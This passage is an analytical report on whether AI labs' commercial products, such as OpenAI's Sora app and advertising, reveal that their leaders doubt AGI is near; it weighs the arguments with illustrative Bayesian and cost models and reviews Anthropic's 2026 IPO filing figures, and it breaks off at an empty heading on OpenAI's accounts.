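# Do AI companies' commercial products show that AGI is not close?

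## What AI labs sell and what they say they are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody sells AGI today, but several companies have said they intend to build it, and some of their leaders have said it may come within a few years. These companies sell chatbot subscriptions, programming tools and advertising. Some observers take these ordinary products as a sign that the companies do not believe their own forecasts. Others think the companies use the products to pay for AGI or prepare for it.

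### Terms

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the plain sense given above, because the systems must work largely without direction and do better than people, not just as well. "Work" is also not limited to desk work, so a strict reader could take the definition to require robots as well.

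Even OpenAI has not kept to one description of AGI. Fifteen months after the charter, in its announcement of a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. An AI that did most jobs slightly better than the average employee would meet the charter's definition but not this one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, traces the variation back to 1997, when an early definition required systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. It also cites a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays reporting by The Information, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI added the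 condition that the systems generate around $100 billion for early investors. Two people who disagree about whether a company expects AGI soon may therefore have different systems in mind.

In this report, "soon" and "imminent" mean within about five years of December 2026, or by the end of 2031. OpenAI's charter uses a shorter period. In it, the company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI gave no date for its own success and called the timeline uncertain.

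Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their main expense is compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. They use it to train a model, which involves processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. They also use it to run the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference. The cost of training a given model does not depend on how many people later use it, while the cost of inference grows with every question customers ask. Labs need compute for both, and often must book it years before they know what customers will want, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

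Labs often describe their sales by a run rate, which is revenue over a short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic gives its formula in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic Files S-1 for ANT IPO with $16.3B H1 2026 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees times 12. A company with $1 billion in usage fees over those 28 days and $100 million in monthly subscription fees would therefore have a run rate of $14.2 billion. If its sales had been close to zero a year earlier, its revenue over the past twelve months would be far lower than that. It would take in $14.2 billion over the next twelve months only if customers kept buying at the same pace.

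### From research lab to seller

OpenAI deliberately began with nothing to sell. In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud division committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The founders made no forecast about human-level AI, saying only that its arrival was hard to predict.

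The expectation about spending did not last. In *AI Generated Business* (2024), a history for the AI Now Institute, the technology journalist Brian Merchant quotes OpenAI's later account of early 2017, when its leaders tried to estimate how much compute AGI might take. They arrived at billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, describes the financial pressures of the time. A project that taught AI systems to play the video game Dota 2 had computing costs estimated in the millions of dollars, and the research director had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. Rival labs inside Google and other cloud companies did not have to pay market rates for servers. Musk, the largest early donor, cut back his commitment in early 2018.

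In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the company's roughly 100 employees would work "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to decide how to create a return only after it had built safe AGI.

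Altman, by then chief executive, repeated this to a live audience that spring. The journalist Connie Loizos asked him how OpenAI would make money, and he answered that it had never made any revenue, had no plans to and had no idea how it might one day do so. He said investors had a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman said they were welcome to, but that he really did think it would happen. Merchant, who is sceptical of OpenAI on almost every other point, sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant it, and notes that after a decade of very low interest rates investors were used to backing companies with no working business plan. The answer was also close to written policy, since OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had signed the March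 announcement.

OpenAI gave up the policy in stages. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Brockman wrote in the announcement that the obvious way to cover the cost of compute was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". He wrote that OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. He told Kahn that licensing was meant to fund the building of AGI, and that OpenAI could refuse a licence that conflicted with its mission.

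Less than eleven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI released an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's machines and receive text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes a free two-month private trial. But OpenAI meant to charge for access, and by September OpenAI (2020) was calling the API its "first commercial product". OpenAI (2020) explained at the launch that commercial products were one way to secure enough funding, and that working with outside customers would show what goes wrong when people use powerful AI in the real world. Altman later said, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, that OpenAI had broken the rules for start-ups by taking four and a half years to launch a product and by building its technology without any idea who the customers would be.

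OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. According to Merchant, the response surprised the company, and members of OpenAI's board learned of the release from Twitter. Within months, OpenAI added a paid tier and began selling to large companies. It kept some habits of a research lab for longer. A 2024 commentary on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog points out that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight to release an Android one. The commentary describes OpenAI and Anthropic as turning into "something resembling regular product companies". OpenAI's legal form also changed in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit. OpenAI replaced the capped returns with conventional shares,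 and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

Anthropic also moved from research to commercial products, in less than half the time OpenAI took. Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021 as an AI safety and research company, and it released its Claude models commercially in early 2023. Google's case is different because it already sold advertising on a vast scale when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Google had chatbot technology before ChatGPT appeared but held it back, partly for fear of bad publicity, according to Merchant, and then rushed to release a rival.

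In its 2019 and 2020 announcements, OpenAI attributed each commercial move to the cost of compute and never cited a change in its view of when AGI would arrive. This is only weak evidence that its view had not changed, because a company that had lost confidence in its central goal would have had the same bills to pay and little reason to tell investors about its doubts.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

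ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Many use it for free, while others, and many employers, buy subscriptions. OpenAI also sells advertising, and for a time it ran a video app, Sora. Anthropic sells subscriptions called Pro and Max, but CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI also sells access by the token. Both companies sell coding agents, which write and test software with limited supervision, and Anthropic sells a similar product, Cowork, for other office work. Anthropic's range of products is narrower than OpenAI's. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* notes that it has stayed out of image generators, browsers and shopping tools, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* adds that it is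 not building an advertising network.

Some of these products are closer to AGI than others, so what they suggest about a lab's beliefs depends on which ones are considered. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) summarizes the company's share filing and reports that its stated business aim is to build systems that carry out complex, multi-step professional tasks on their own. Systems that could do this in most professions would be AGI in the plain sense. A better coding agent is therefore a product and, if the company is right about its technology, a partial version of what it says it is building, while an advertisement next to a chatbot's answer is only something to sell.

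### The question in two steps

The claim that commercial products show AGI to be far off joins two inferences, and each can fail without the other.

The first argument is that a lab's products are evidence of what its leaders believe, because if they expected AGI soon, the lab would sell less, sell other things, or sell nothing. Whether this is true depends on what other reasons such a lab might have to sell products. It also depends on whose beliefs are in question, since a company's chief executive, its researchers and the managers who run its advertising may expect quite different things. A product is better evidence of what the people who decided to fund it believe than of what others at the company believe.

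The second inference is from what lab leaders believe to when AGI will arrive. If the products proved that the leaders of every frontier lab privately expect AGI no earlier than 2050, that would be a serious finding about their honesty. But it would be evidence about when AGI will arrive only to the extent that those leaders can predict it well, and sincere experts in this field have been badly wrong before. Merchant recalls that many leading AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s predicted that within a generation a machine would be able to do anything a person can. The labs' beliefs still deserve some weight because they have inside knowledge. However, OpenAI did not foresee how its own chatbot would be received, although forecasting demand for a product is different from forecasting progress in research.

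Observers interpret the products in four ways, and more than one may fit a single company. Some take the products as a sign that the lab does not expect AGI soon. Others think the lab sells them to earn or attract the money it needs to train frontier models. A third explanation is that labs offer them partly because customers' use supplies training data. A fourth is that they are insurance in case AGI comes late or earns its makers little.

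## The inference from products to beliefs, and its weak points

Sora, OpenAI's video app, turned written descriptions into short videos and showed users a feed of videos that other people had made. In October 2025, soon after the app came out, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that a company expecting to transform the economy would not have built it, which suggests that OpenAI does not expect to do so.

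### Newport's argument

Newport begins with lab leaders' public claims. Altman had compared the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's main new model of 2025, to the first atomic bomb test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI might soon automate half of white-collar jobs. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman had written that software would do more and more of people's work, and that this change was coming sooner than most people believed.

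OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2025 did not seem to fit these statements. It released Sora, an app that resembled TikTok, and Altman said that ChatGPT might soon offer erotica to adults. Sora was not even obviously a good business. A $20 monthly subscription bought up to 50 low-resolution videos. Newport points out that TikTok is so much cheaper to run that it can stay free and pay the people who make its videos.

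Newport's inference from this mismatch to what the companies believe also assumes that a company about to reshape the world would not be "seeking to make a quick buck" from advertisements next to fake videos of historical figures. He treats this as obvious, but there is an economic argument for it. If AGI is a few years away and enormously valuable, engineers and chips are worth far more in AGI research than in a video app. A company that assigns them to the app must think AGI is further off, or worth less, than it has said.

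Newport concludes that OpenAI spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, then realised that the result was not powerful enough to change the world all at once. If Newport is right, OpenAI's leaders lowered their expectations because they had seen the limits of their own models, and the app is evidence about the technology as well as the company.

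The argument deserves attention because lab leaders have a motive to exaggerate how close AGI is. Griffin (2025), in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, describes the industry's talk of AGI as a plea for funding. Making a forecast takes no resources, while releasing an app uses chips and staff and puts some of the company's reputation at risk. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people believe or want from what they do instead of what they say. The method is most useful when acting takes far more resources than talking.

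Some of Newport's details are weaker than his main point. Amodei's forecast about jobs is not evidence of what OpenAI believed, since Amodei runs a rival company. The advertisements in Sora were also a prediction, since Newport describes the app as charging for subscriptions. A reader commenting on the essay asked how an app that makes no money could be a cash grab. Newport could answer that companies often misjudge what will make money. But the more money Sora was likely to lose, the less it looks like the choice of a company that had given up on AGI and settled for profit.

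### An earlier turn towards products

Other writers had noticed labs moving towards products well before Sora. The 2024 commentary that Willison quoted on his weblog was by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. That August, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) expanded it in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They argued that ChatGPT's success had misled the labs. Because people found so many unexpected uses for it, OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on better models and assumed that useful products would follow. In their account, the companies then had to learn that people won't pay for a model just because it can do a task.

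Much of the essay explains why. A travel assistant that books the right destination 90 percent of the time is capable of the task, but nobody would rely on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the methods used to reach 90 percent would reach 100. They listed cost, privacy, security and user interface design as further obstacles. They expected large economic effects to take a decade or more, not a year or two.

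Narayanan and Kapoor were as doubtful about rapid change as Newport, but they based their doubts on the obstacles rather than the products. They explained the products as labs correcting a commercial mistake, which a lab could do without changing its mind about AGI. If OpenAI was already becoming a product company in mid-2024, disappointment with GPT-5 a year later cannot have started that shift, although it may have sped it up.

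They also saw the two labs diverging. They wrote that Anthropic had recognised the need for products too, but had been hiring researchers from OpenAI who cared more about AGI and felt out of place at OpenAI. If researchers move between labs for this reason, a lab's products partly reflect who has left it.

### The replies

Altman gave the most direct reply. He was answering a post on X, reproduced in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, that contrasted his recent appeal for trillions of dollars to cure cancer with the launch of "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads". Altman wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort went into AGI. He added that it was nice to make people smile and, with luck, to earn some money "given all that compute need". He also wrote that when ChatGPT came out, people had asked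 where AGI was then too, and that "reality is nuanced when it comes to optimal trajectories for a company".

This funding reading challenges Newport's premise that a lab close to AGI would not bother with small profits, because a lab that cannot pay for its next model will not reach AGI at all. Altman had an obvious interest in giving this answer, and he worded it in a way that left a good deal open. His phrase "research effort" does not cover the chips that generate videos for users or the engineers who maintain an app. OpenAI could have devoted nearly all its researchers to AGI while spending a large part of its compute on Sora. When it decided to close the app the following March, it said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

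*If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* (Popst, 2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a longer defence. It opens with fourteen arguments of the same form as Newport's. For example, people say that if superintelligence were near, OpenAI would not sell ads, Anthropic would not be hiring software developers, and OpenAI's employees would not be selling their shares. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, which is a higher standard than AGI, but the argument has the same form for both.

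Popst's main explanation is that investors judge labs more by revenue than by what their models can do. A lab that spent only its own revenue would lose to a rival willing to run larger losses with investors' money. The labs therefore need outside capital, and most investors will fund a forecast they can put in a spreadsheet, such as a commission on online shopping, but not a promise that a future AI will invent a hundred drugs. Once a lab has promised them an advertising business, it has to build one, even if its leaders think that business will be meaningless in a few years.

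This account is plausible, but if OpenAI tells investors what they are ready to believe, it may do the same with recruits, politicians and those investors who do want to hear about AGI. The company's public forecasts, like its products, would then be less informative about its beliefs.

Popst also defends the hedging reading, in which products are insurance. A couple of hundred engineers, paid largely in shares, cost little compared with training a frontier model. OpenAI could lose to Google if progress stalled and it had no such products. Even if progress continued, AGI might not be profitable. Popst puts Chinese models about six months behind the leaders, and thinks that by 2028 many customers may prefer an older free model to the newest one at full price. A lab that expected this would want other ways to make money. The weak point is the claim that the insurance is cheap, which may be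 true of a shopping feature but is much less true of an app that generates video.

Popst also argues that the labs distrust one another and believe that only the first to build superintelligence will profit, but concedes that much of the account of these rivalries lacks sources. The argument may even support the inference that labs selling entertainment do not believe AGI is close. If only the winner profits, taking chips from research does more to hurt a lab's prospects, so a lab that believed this should be especially reluctant to spend chips on entertainment unless the entertainment brings in more chips than it uses. Popst writes that all the lab leaders wholeheartedly believe they are about to succeed, but this is the point in dispute. The essay shows that a lab with this belief might sell these products, but it does not show that the labs hold the belief.

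People discussing Sora and Atlas, an AI web browser that OpenAI released in the same season, offered a wider range of explanations online for these products. Some people suggested that customers' use helps to train models. A browser can record how people carry out tasks on websites, which is useful for teaching an AI to do the same. Users of a video app notice when objects move in impossible ways, which helps to find errors in how the model simulates physics. Others suggested that researchers are the scarce resource at OpenAI, so hiring ordinary engineers to build an app does not slow progress toward AGI.

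Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related point in May 2026 about Gemini Omni, which Google had presented as a fun tool for altering home videos. He told Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world" and that models of this kind could be the key to it (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). This is a good reason to train a video model but a weaker reason to build a social network around one, because a lab doesn't have to run a feed to learn most of what it can from training the model.

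Several participants in those discussions sided with the sceptics. One argued that OpenAI could have built apps to hold people's attention as early as 2023, but had more promising options then and turned to these apps only after those options failed. Another doubted that AGI was still OpenAI's only goal. This participant thought that talk of AGI now served an ordinary financial plan, and that the products would let the company survive if AGI took decades. A third thought OpenAI was trying to become an "everything app" that handles all of a person's business online, because only that could justify its valuation.

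The most cynical answer was that Sora and Atlas were likely to make money, and that OpenAI's structure no longer allowed it to turn down a profit. This answer undercuts Newport's argument, although it sounds like support for it. If a company takes every profitable opportunity regardless of what its leaders expect, its products don't show what they expect.

### How much a product can reveal

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong these arguments have to be. It combines a starting probability that the belief is held with the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the belief were held divided by how likely the evidence would be if the belief were not held. The further this ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. All the numbers below are illustrative and not estimated from data.

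Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain lab expects AGI soon. Suppose also that a lab that expects AGI soon has a 90 percent chance of selling products, since it needs money, and that any other lab has a 98 percent chance. Out of 1,000 such labs, 300 would expect AGI soon, and 270 of those would sell products. Of the other 700, 686 would. Of the 956 labs that sell products, 270 would therefore expect AGI soon, so learning that the lab sells products lowers the observer's estimate from 30 percent to about 28 percent.

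An odd product, such as a feed of joke videos, is stronger evidence than a paid chatbot that a lab doesn't expect AGI soon. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 labs expect AGI soon, and that each of these has a 0.3 probability of launching an odd product, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. Then about 90 of the 300 and 420 of the 700 would launch one. Only 90 of these 510 labs expect AGI soon, so the launch lowers the estimated probability that a lab does from 30 percent to about 18. Newport was therefore right to base his case on Sora and erotica rather than on OpenAI charging for ChatGPT. But 18 percent is still far from showing that the lab doesn't expect AGI soon. To lower the estimate to 5 percent, a lab without that expectation would have to be about eight times as likely to launch the product as a lab with it.

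The replies from Altman and Popst all concern the probability that a lab that believes AGI is close would launch such a product. An observer persuaded to raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 would end with a 26 percent estimate that the lab holds this belief. Raising the estimate above the original 30 percent would require showing that labs with this belief are more likely than others to launch odd products, and neither Altman nor Popst claims that.

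Each new product counts as separate evidence only if the decisions to launch them were independent. If the decisions to launch Sora, erotica and advertising were independent, and each halved the odds that the lab believes AGI is close, the estimate would fall from 30 percent to about 5. If they all followed from one decision to build a large consumer business, the later products add little evidence beyond the first. Suppose that after launching Sora, a lab that believes AGI is close has a 0.8 probability of also selling advertising, and any other lab has a 0.9 probability. Advertising then lowers the estimate only from 18 percent to 16.

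The companies' decisions about advertising do not fit neatly with the disbelief reading. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. That same month, Hassabis told Axios that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant and that he expected AGI in five to ten years, later than his counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic were suggesting (*DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, 2026). If advertising were a sign of low expectations, the lab with the more distant forecast should have been the first to sell it. Google already earns a great deal from search ads and felt no immediate pressure to add more, so OpenAI's greater need for money explains the contrast better than its beliefs about AGI do.

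A sceptic can fairly object that this comparison relies on public forecasts, which proponents of the disbelief reading distrust. Public forecasts can also change quickly while a company's business stays much the same. By October 2026 Hassabis was saying that AGI would arrive in two to three years, according to a Wall Street Journal interview relayed in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). He uses a demanding definition of AGI, and would ask whether an AI that knew only the science of 1901 could work out for itself what Einstein published in 1905. Between the two interviews, Google kept launching consumer products, including Gemini Omni.

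### When a launch pays

The probabilities in these examples have to come from somewhere, and a simple model of the decision to launch shows what they depend on. Let a product cost 1 unit. It will be worth g if AGI is near and h if AGI is not near, and the lab puts the probability that AGI is near at p. Launching pays if

p × g + (1 − p) × h > 1.

Suppose the product would be worthless if AGI were near, so g = 0, but would return ten times its cost otherwise, so h = 10. The condition becomes 10 × (1 − p) > 1, which holds for any p below 0.9. A lab that thought AGI was 80 percent likely to be near would still expect to get back twice what it spent. Launching the product would show only that the lab put that probability below 90 percent.

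The result depends heavily on how good the product is. If h is 2 instead of 10, launching is worthwhile only when p is below 0.5, and if h is 1.25, only when p is below 0.2. A launch is therefore most revealing when the company expected little from the product. Newport's point about Sora's running costs suggests a low h. But Platformer reported that Sora was the third most downloaded app in Apple's US store within days, even though people needed an invitation to use it. Downloads are not profits, but OpenAI could reasonably have hoped for a very large business.

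The value of g can be above zero, since a product that earns back its cost within a year or two is worth having even if AGI arrives in four. If g is 1.2 and h is above 1, launching pays at every value of p, so an outsider learns nothing from the launch about the lab's expectations. This is the funding reading. Under the hedging reading, g is low and h is high, so a launch puts a loose upper limit on the lab's confidence that AGI is close.

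The model leaves out several things that a real lab has to consider, and some of them support Newport's argument. The most important is compute. Axios reported in March 2026 that all the frontier companies were short of processing power for both research and customers. When chips are scarce, running an app displaces research, and that research is worth most if AGI is near. Suppose the lost research is worth 5 units if AGI is near and nothing if it is not. With g = 0 and h = 10, launching now is worthwhile only when p is below 0.6. If the lost research is worth 20 units, the limit falls to 0.3. Launching an app that uses a lot of compute can therefore be much stronger evidence that a lab doubts AGI is near than launching one that uses little.

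Commercial products also take up managers' attention, since an executive who is handling complaints about fake videos has less time for the next model. They can damage a lab's reputation too. Hassabis warned that advertising in an assistant could weaken users' trust, and a lab that expects to ask governments and the public to trust it with AGI has more to lose from that than an ordinary software company.

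Competition has the opposite effect. If a rival will take the users that a lab turns away, the lab must either launch the product or fall behind. Launching is then attractive at higher values of p, so a launch is weaker evidence of what the lab believes.

The model also treats a company as one person with one value of p. *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*, a TechCrunch report from the week of Sora's launch, shows why this is wrong. Former employees told TechCrunch that the consumer business could in theory serve the mission by paying for research and spreading the technology, but the launch made researchers uneasy. Those researchers may put p at 0.8 and the managers of a consumer division at 0.2. An app reflects the estimate of whoever controlled its budget, but Newport wants to know what the people with the best view of the technology have concluded.

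### From belief to AGI itself

Even certain knowledge of a lab's beliefs would tell us less about whether AGI is near than it might seem. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near, and that a lab's leaders have a 50 percent chance of expecting it soon if it is near and a 25 percent chance if it is not. Those leaders are useful forecasters, since they are twice as likely to expect AGI soon when it is near as when it is not. These figures also give the 30 percent chance of belief used at the start of the earlier example.

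Proof that the lab's leaders did not expect AGI soon would lower the chance that AGI is near from 20 percent to about 14. An odd product is weaker evidence, lowering the chance that they expect AGI soon from 30 percent to 18, and so the chance that AGI is near from 20 percent to a little under 18. The mere fact that the lab sells something lowers the chance that AGI is near by a fraction of a point. The evidence weakens at each step because a lab that expects AGI soon might have launched the product anyway, and a lab that doesn't expect it might be mistaken.

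Newport could reply that lab leaders may be much better forecasters than these figures imply, because they see unreleased models and failed experiments. That is possible, but his own case does not rely on secret knowledge. Anyone could use GPT-5 and judge it, and Griffin called it weak and disappointing based on the public version. When outsiders can examine a model themselves, guessing what its makers privately think of it adds little.

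A better argument of this type is based on how labs train their models instead of what they sell. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points to the many companies that build practice environments for AI. Labs buy these environments to teach models one skill after another by trial and reward, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

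This is stronger evidence than a video app because the people who make training decisions know the technology, and because the practice is evidence of what current models lack as well as of what people believe. But the choice Patel offers is too narrow. Teaching a model to use Excel may be pointless in three years and still pay for itself in one, just as a product with a positive g can be worth launching shortly before AGI. Some of the skills may also help to build the better learner, since a model that has practised programming can assist with AI research even if it didn't learn to program the way a person does.

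### Arguments that fit any outcome

A sceptic may feel that no product could count against the labs. Defenders can say that a product that makes money pays for research, one that loses money supplies data, one that does neither is insurance, and one that is cancelled shows the lab is focusing on AGI. A belief that fits every possible observation is unfalsifiable, and it gains no support from those observations. Defenders can be just as flexible with forecasts, taking a lab at its word when it predicts AGI but explaining its modest revenue projections as something said to reassure investors.

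Popst makes the matching charge against sceptics. When a lab hires people, they say its AI cannot do the work, and when it cuts costs, they say the business is failing. Both charges are fair against some of the people who argue this way, because they decide what an observation means only after seeing it. But neither charge shows that the underlying question has no answer. Labs may hire and cut costs for good reasons at different times.

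Bayes' rule prevents this, because if seeing a piece of evidence would lower an estimate, not seeing it must raise the estimate. In the example above, 210 of the 300 believing labs and 280 of the other 700 never launch an odd product. An observer who would drop from 30 percent to 18 on seeing such a product must therefore rise to about 43 percent on learning that a lab has none. Anyone who takes Sora as a sign of OpenAI's disbelief should also take Anthropic's avoidance of image generators and shopping tools as a sign of Anthropic's belief. Likewise, a defender who says that cancelling Sora showed a commitment to AGI has to admit that launching it was at least weak evidence against that commitment.

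The four readings also imply predictions that can be stated in advance. The table lists what one would expect if each reading were the main explanation of a lab's products.

| What to look at | Disbelief | Funding | Data | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of revenue | Spending on training levels off, and earnings go into products and eventually to shareholders | Earnings, and the investment they attract, go mainly into training | The lab accepts losses on services whose use helps training | Most money goes into training, with a small, steady share for products that would pay if AGI came late |
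| Compute shares | Customers' share grows at the expense of research | Research keeps a large share, and serving customers earns more than it costs | Compute goes to the services that teach models most, even if they earn little | Products with no research value get only a small share |
| Training data | The lab uses customers' data mainly to improve products and target ads | No particular prediction | The lab seeks the right to train on customers' activity, and its models measurably improve as a result | No particular prediction |
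| Cancelled products | Unprofitable products go, and so do costly research projects with no product in view | Products that use more compute than they pay for go first | Products survive losses as long as their data remain useful | Side products go when the lab grows more confident that AGI is near, or when compute runs short |
| Withheld models | Rare, since an unsold model earns nothing | Short, unless using the model internally is worth more than selling it | Rare, since an unreleased model gathers no data from customers | Possible, with older products covering the bills in the meantime |
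| Contract lengths | Long commitments, sized to expected demand from customers | Large commitments to compute that present sales could not cover | Long agreements matter mainly where they secure data | A mixture of long and short commitments, with ways out |

Some rows distinguish between the readings better than others. A cancelled product is consistent with nearly all of them unless we know whether it was losing money, using scarce chips or supplying useful data. A lab may withhold a model because of a safety policy rather than a forecast. Spending is clearer evidence. If a lab's revenue rose for several years while its spending on research and training stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the funding reading. A defender could switch to the data reading only if the lab's models were also improving through customers' use.

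More than one explanation can be true of the same company, but anyone who combines them has to show how much each contributes. Someone who says that OpenAI sells advertising for money and ran Sora partly for data should be able to say roughly how much the advertising earns and what the models learned from the videos. If the advertising earns little compared with the cost of training, and nobody can identify anything the models learned, it becomes more plausible that OpenAI doubts AGI is close, even though it can still give a reason for each product.

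## Whether product revenue pays for frontier training

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs, while OpenAI's covered about 48 percent. Sales help both companies fund research. Anthropic can pay for most of its compute with money from customers. OpenAI needs investors to pay for much of its compute, and its sales matter partly because they persuade investors to do so.

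### Anthropic's accounts

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances comes from the S-1 it published on 26 October 2026. Anthropic had announced in June that it had given the regulator a confidential draft (Anthropic, 2026). Misleading statements in an S-1 carry legal liability, so its figures deserve more trust than leaks and interviews. The public version ran to more than 400 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), but its accounts stopped at the end of June. Anthropic added third-quarter accounts in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these are unaudited.

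Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports growth of 1,089 percent over the previous year, which implies revenue of about $390 million in 2024, Claude's first full year on sale. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone. The private research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* attributes 79 percent of revenue in those nine months to usage fees and 21 percent to subscriptions.

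The table compares this revenue with the cost of compute and the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before gains or losses on financing. The figures come from The Indian Express, Rijo and Sacra, except those for the first quarter of 2026, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
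|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | 201% | −$2.14bn |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $8.95bn | 55% | −$0.69bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 72% | −$1.67bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 48% | +$0.97bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 58% | −$0.57bn |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent two dollars on compute for every dollar it earned, so revenue from customers could have covered at most half of its compute spending. A year later it spent 55 cents per dollar earned, because revenue had grown fourteenfold while compute spending had nearly quadrupled. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that headcount rose by about 170 percent in the year to September, while revenue over the preceding twelve months rose by about 1,200 percent.

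This roughly fits the view that product revenue pays for frontier training, because a large part of what customers pay goes to compute. But Anthropic's compute expense covers both training models and running them for customers, so the total doesn't show how much customers contributed to training.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter and compute expense by $4.3 billion, so the increase in compute expense equalled about 80 percent of the increase in revenue. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, which costs much more than compute booked for several years, and $2.0 billion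 in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, which took no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The expensive compute is harder to interpret. A company might pay almost any price for chips because it thinks AGI is close, or because it has more orders than it can fill.

Anthropic's cash flow also suggests that the company is close to covering its own costs. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of the year, because it rents nearly all of its computing capacity.

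Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, an Associated Press report, attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Under these agreements, investors had given Anthropic money in exchange for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

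Suppose an investor lends $100 on terms that convert the loan into $100 worth of shares, and the company's valuation then quadruples. The company now owes the investor shares worth $400. Accounting rules require it to record the extra $300 as a loss, even though it has not paid anyone. The loss grows as investors become more optimistic about the company. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the notes have in effect already become shares.

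Only $1.26 billion of the $9.7 billion that remains after the adjustment was operating loss. The operating loss, about one-eightieth of the net loss, is the relevant figure for judging whether customers pay Anthropic's costs.

### OpenAI's accounts

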